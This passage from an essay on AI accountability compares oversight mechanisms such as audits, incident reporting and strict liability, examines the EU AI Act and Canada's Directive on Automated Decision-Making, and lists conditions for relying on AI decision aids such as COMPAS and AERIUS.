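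| Independent audit | Informed questions and a judgment | Consequences, unless someone must act on the findings |
| Incident reporting | Facts about failures for a forum to examine | Failures that nobody noticed |
| Impact assessment | A written justification to compare with later results | Scrutiny, if the organisation assesses itself |
| Strict liability with insurance | Compensation and a financial consequence | An explanation, since an insurer can pay without one |

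Requiring a named person to take responsibility for each output comes closest to the arrangement for human experts. In English planning inquiries, anyone who uses AI to prepare evidence must already accept responsibility for the content. This rule suits a consultant who writes a few reports a month. But a radiologist who signs 200 outputs in a four-hour session has 72 seconds for each, and her signature is mainly a record of whom a patient can sue. The person who signs must have the time and power to disagree with the output.

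Incident reports are useful because individual users see too few cases to recognise a pattern. Suppose a fault makes a system miss a tumour in one scan out of 2,000. A doctor who reads 1,000 scans a year will see this about once every two years and may put it down to bad luck. If 50 hospitals each process 20,000 scans a year and report their misses, the developer and regulator could learn of up to 500 cases. Filing a report is not an admission of fault, and staff will file more reports if they do not expect to be punished for it.

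Strict liability gives developers a reason to reduce errors even when nobody can prove carelessness. Suppose a system causes one serious injury in 10,000 scans and each injury costs £400,000. A developer that must pay for every injury bears an average cost of £40 per scan, and would save £20 per scan by halving the errors. But a hospital can also cause injuries by using the system badly, which the developer cannot easily prevent. Berz suggests that legislators might divide liability in proportion to each party's contribution, or create a no-fault compensation scheme for cases where nobody can trace the cause. A no-fault scheme would help patients sooner, but it would remove developers' incentive to reduce errors unless those with more errors paid more into it.

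### The EU AI Act and Canada's directive

The EU's AI Act combines several of these structures. Developers of high-risk systems must test and document them before sale. Organisations that use them, called deployers, must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs. Many public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

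Most of this does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as assessing the risk that someone will reoffend, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation if a listed high-risk system contributed to a decision that significantly harms them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is in a separate chapter and may formally apply already, but it depends on the list of high-risk uses and will probably have little effect before December 2027. A European defendant in Loomis's position could use it. Most patients could not, because diagnostic software is generally classed as high-risk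 for being a medical device, not for being on the list. Environmental permits are not on the list either, so the right would not cover AERIUS's figures.

Giorgetti and colleagues point out that the Act gives little guidance on how to make human oversight effective. Green also presents evidence that people are poor at catching algorithms' errors, so it is risky to treat the overseer as the main safeguard. The Act leaves compensation to other laws, and the European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have helped victims prove fault.

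Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019, and departments had to comply from April 2020. It covers federal systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Before using one, a department must complete and publish a questionnaire about the system's possible effects. The answers determine which of four levels the system falls under, from minor effects that are easy to reverse to severe and permanent ones. The requirements for outside review, explanation and approval increase with the level, and a person must make the final decision at the top two levels.

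The directive makes a senior official in charge of the programme, normally an assistant deputy minister, responsible for meeting these requirements. That gives parliamentary committees and auditors someone to question, which the Loomis case lacked. Departments must also tell people how they can challenge a decision. The main weakness is that each department fills in the questionnaire about its own system and has some reason to report a low level of impact. The directive imposes no fines, so consequences come mainly through internal discipline, the courts and publicity.

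### What must exist before someone defers

A doctor or judge who cannot check an output depends on other people having checked the system. Before she relies on it, four things should be in place:

- An identifiable organisation has accepted responsibility for using the system for this purpose.
- People independent of the developer have tested the current version, or one shown to perform equally well, in a comparable setting.
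- The organisation keeps the inputs, output and version long enough for an affected person to bring a claim.
- A body with access to those records and to reports of failures can question the organisation and stop the use.

Even if accuracy is all that matters, the tests are enough only on the day the testers finish. After that, the vendor updates the software, the patients change, and the company learns of errors it would prefer not to publish. Someone needs a duty to keep looking and a reason to report what they find. Koskinen is right that the judge also has to trust the people who vouch for the tool.

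The other structures are desirable for different reasons. Compensation matters to an injured patient, but knowing that an insurer will pay does not make a diagnosis more likely to be right. Naming a person responsible for every output adds little if the system has a strong record and nobody has time to review each case. An impact assessment is most useful while officials are still deciding whether to buy a tool.

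COMPAS did not meet these conditions at Loomis's sentencing, because no one had validated it locally and no one could explain its method to the judge. AERIUS comes closer. RIVM maintains it and publishes its methods, and Dutch courts can stop authorities from relying on it, but its forecasts for single farms are still hard to test.

If some of these conditions are not met, a decision-maker may still use the aid's output as a reason to look for evidence she can assess. For example, a doctor can order a scan after a warning from an untested system. A judge who reads an unvalidated risk score usually has no comparable test to order, so she should leave the score out of her decision.
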